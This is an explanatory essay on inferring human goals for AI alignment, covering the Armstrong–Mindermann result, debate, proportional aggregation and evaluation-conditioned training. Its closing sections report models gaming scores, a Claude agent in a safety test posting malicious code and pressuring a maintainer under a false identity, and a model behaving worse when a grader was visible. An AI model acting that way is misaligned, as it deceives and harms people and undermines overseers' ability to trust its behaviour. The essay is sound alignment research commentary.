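Christiano's *easy* goal inference problem is to work out what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of experiences. He considered even this problem wide open. A perfect model of the person's behaviour only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, it also needs information about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

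Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a person's choices reflect their goals or their biases. In their notation, a person has a goal R and a *planner* p, which is a rule, including any biases, that turns goals into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). If an overseer always picks the calmer of two medical answers, at least four pairs of goal and planner produce this behaviour.

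| Goal | Planner | What would help the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Good health | Takes a calm tone as a sign of accuracy | Accurate answers |
| Comfort | Chooses perfectly | Reassuring answers |
| To be alarmed | Always chooses what serves the goal least | Alarming answers |
| None | Follows a habit | Nothing in particular |

The example of two worlds with identical answers showed that comparisons can't separate quality from bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is broader, since it covers everything a person would do in every possible situation. New experiments, such as giving the overseer more time, provide more behaviour to observe, but an observer can still attribute it to any of the goals by adjusting the planner. A goal may also never show in behaviour, as when a patient wants to know whether they are dying but never dares to ask.

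The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Let K measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Any pair that fits the behaviour can also be run to produce it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the behaviour's own description. Now take a goal that rewards the person for doing whatever they in fact do, and a planner that chooses perfectly. Writing down this empty pair (p₀, R₀) takes little more than a description of the behaviour. For fixed numbers c₁ and c₂,

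$$K(p,R)\ge K(\pi)-c_1\ \text{ for every pair that fits},\qquad K(p_0,R_0)\le K(\pi)+c_2.$$

The empty pair is therefore always close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the true pair is probably longer, because it must also separate the person's goals from their mistakes. If it is 40 bits longer, and each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the true pair starts out about a trillion times less probable. Simplicity also does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions to the program.

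Yet people infer one another's goals every day, much better than chance, because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. If the user with chest pain later has a heart attack and says, "I wish it had warned me," most people would take that as evidence that the user wanted accuracy all along. Strictly, the remark is just more behaviour that a strange enough planner could explain. Armstrong and Mindermann accept assumptions of this kind and deny only that a machine could deduce them from observation.

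A second reply is to model mistakes more realistically. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that most models of how people infer goals treat errors as random slips in action, which leaves out mistaken plans and goals. MIT CSAIL describes researchers who instead assume that people plan a few steps, act, and then plan again. A model of limited thinking gives more weight to easy decisions as evidence of what people want. For example, someone who refuses to hand over $1,000 shows that they want to keep it. If they then lose $1,000 because they can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, the loss reflects their limited ability rather than their preferences. Similarly, an overseer's plain statement that they want to stay healthy should count for more than their choice between two technical answers.

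A machine could also try to learn people's errors from data. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah discusses an attempt to learn people's errors and their goals at the same time. One version used some tasks where the goal was already known, and another assumed that people are roughly rational. Learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the researchers had to replace an exact planner with an approximate one that a neural network could learn, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the errors improved it.

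Narrow tasks require few assumptions about what people want and how they err. A navigation system can assume that drivers want to reach their destination and sometimes take a wrong turn. Designing a city or running a company requires many more assumptions, and whoever writes them decides which of people's choices the machine will treat as errors.

### Standards that suit the system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone a system affects should help negotiate those standards. One of its objections to using preferences as the target is that they don't show people's reasons. For example, two people may both choose the reassuring answer, one out of fear and the other out of trust. It also argues that a single score may not be able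 to represent values such as honesty and kindness, which people may not be willing to trade off against each other at any fixed rate.

For the chest-pain question, a standard might require the assistant to mention serious causes that fit the symptoms, say how soon to seek care, and avoid needless alarm. Only the accurate response meets this standard, however pleasant the reassuring one is to read. The overseer now checks each response against the standard instead of saying which one they like. Christiano and colleagues used a simple standard of this kind when they told overseers to prefer an upright robot, and it apparently helped.

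However, the overseer still has to apply the standard, and can make the same errors in doing so. Someone who doesn't know about angina can't tell whether a response has left out a serious cause. Standards also conflict, because a full list of possible causes may be alarming. Professional standards have also been wrong. For example, doctors once routinely withheld cancer diagnoses from patients, believing this was for the patients' own good.

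Defenders can answer that people can at least challenge a written standard. Patients can read it and object, and a specialist can check the disputed point instead of every response. Nobody can challenge a reward model's millions of fitted numbers in that way. Whether this defence succeeds depends on who negotiates the standard and how the negotiation ends when they disagree. *Beyond Preferences* leaves both questions to politics more than to engineering.

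### A fair compromise among many people

If people disagree about what they want, choosing one person's view can be unfair to the rest, so Kim and colleagues argue for proportional shares. The purest version of their idea is the *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and gives everyone that person's favourite.

A proportional rule also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. Kim and colleagues require that, whatever a group with a share w of the population reports, its favourite appears with probability at most

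$$\gamma_1 w+\gamma_2,\qquad \gamma_1+\gamma_2=1,\ \gamma_1>0.$$

If γ₁ is 0.8, a group of 30% can't push the probability of its favourite above 44%. The usual methods set no such limit, and under them even a small group may be able to make its favourite certain to be chosen.

If 70% of the public prefer the reassuring response to chest pain, a proportional system reassures 70% of users, chosen at random, and warns the other 30%. This is better than warning nobody, but the users it reassures are at the same risk as the users it warns. A compromise is fair when people want different things, but here nearly everyone wants the same thing and most are wrong about how to get it.

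One could therefore settle factual questions with evidence and keep compromise for matters such as tone or level of detail. For tone, a lottery is often unnecessary too, since the system can ask each user. But people disagree about where to draw the line between facts and wishes. For example, whether a 2% risk of heart disease justifies a worrying message depends on both. Whoever draws that line usually also chooses whom to survey and which options to offer, and both choices can change the outcome of any vote.

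### Helping the overseer judge

A developer can try to inform the real overseer instead of modelling a better-informed one. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In *critique*, an AI system points out flaws in a response before a person judges it.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read in full, while debaters who had the text argued for opposite answers and quoted from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who had been told to argue for one answer, which was correct half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on similar questions, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges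 without help. The stories in both studies came from QuALITY, the collection on which Wen and colleagues' trained model misled evaluators. Those evaluators, like the judges with a single adviser, heard only one side.

Results vary more when people already hold strong views. In a study of COVID-19 claims by Rahman and colleagues (2025), debate between two AI systems made human judges about 10% more accurate than a single AI adviser did. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 5% for sceptical ones. AI critics can also introduce errors. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find bugs in code, and it sometimes invented them. People working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

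Xing's model suggests that such protocols help to the extent that they raise the overseer's attention to the comparisons that matter. Suppose the accurate response about chest pain is truly 2 points better, but the overseer's attention is only 0.1 and a liking for calm answers contributes −1.05. The log odds of choosing the accurate response are then 0.1 × 2 − 1.05 = −0.85, which gives the 30% seen earlier. If a debate raises attention to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the log odds become 0.55 and the overseer chooses correctly 63% of the time. If the charm of the debater on the reassuring side also moves the −1.05 to −2, the share falls to 40%.

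The story experiments favour debate because a quotation can settle many of the questions and one debater always defends the right answer. Debate may lack these advantages when both systems share a misconception, or when the decisive argument is too long for the judge to follow. The overseer formally has the final say, but the judgement also depends on the debaters and on the developer who trained them and chose the format.

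### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-conditioned training* labels poor feedback rather than improving it. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator that gave the feedback. In deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want. In August 2026, Harris, Corra and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They compared it with ordinary training on the same data and with a control with shuffled labels, which would also show any gain that came merely from adding text to the prompt.

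The first task was to write even-handedly about politics. Harris and colleagues generated 3,240 pairs of prompts and answered each from one of four slanted viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the results, naming the viewpoint in each prompt, then tested it with the new label "UNBIASED". In the second task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points, where s was the evaluator's "suggestibility". In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test label described an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0%.

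| | No training | Ordinary training | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums accepted (false-positive rate) | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Correct verdicts on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The correct labels clearly helped in both tasks. In the political task, however, they recovered only 15 of the 32 percentage points lost to training on slanted answers, so a developer who could skip that training would do better. The untrained model refused more often (8.7% of the time, compared with 0.5%), and a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers judged even-handedness. The arithmetic result is an average of nine runs. In six, the model learned to follow the label, and in three it remained as sycophantic as before.

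The arithmetic reward also made the test easier than it sounds. If suggestibility (s) is spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong sum earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so the reward doesn't favor honesty in a model trained without labels. A model that sees the labels can learn that honesty earns more whenever s is below 1, which is half the time. The 0% label is outside the training range, but it is past the end where honesty already earned more. The political task is harder in this respect because no viewpoint in training was neutral.

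For medical answers, a model might be trained with the label "chosen by a lay reader in one minute" and then used with the label "approved by a cardiologist with the full notes". It would then rely on its own idea of what a cardiologist approves of. Harris and colleagues connect this with the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is getting a model to report what it internally represents as true instead of what a judge would believe from limited evidence. A label that describes a stricter judge might achieve this, or the model might only learn to satisfy stricter judges. The model's interpretation of the developer's description determines each answer, and no overseer corrects that interpretation unless the developer checks separately.

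### Christiano's warning about high scores

In October 2026, Christiano called training on human judgements "extremely difficult to scale" and said that it would probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) begins by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He adds that he has no quantitative model behind this and that any figure would be a subjective opinion.

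*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the warning that developers give a model an incentive to score highly on its task rather than teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. The publisher's summary of the lectures adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano gave the example of a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project and created a false identity to pressure the project's maintainer. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the lectures, told the audience that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

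Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in an interview a few days later Christiano still expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. The warning applies to all the targets above, because a developer has to turn any of them into some kind of score to train towards it.

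An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 had mixed results on how far a habit of chasing scores spreads. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes it, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed automatically graded tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on other graded tasks. On tasks without hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. Evaluation-conditioned training depends on the same sensitivity to who is judging, though Harris and colleagues used a description of a strict evaluator to bring out better behaviour.
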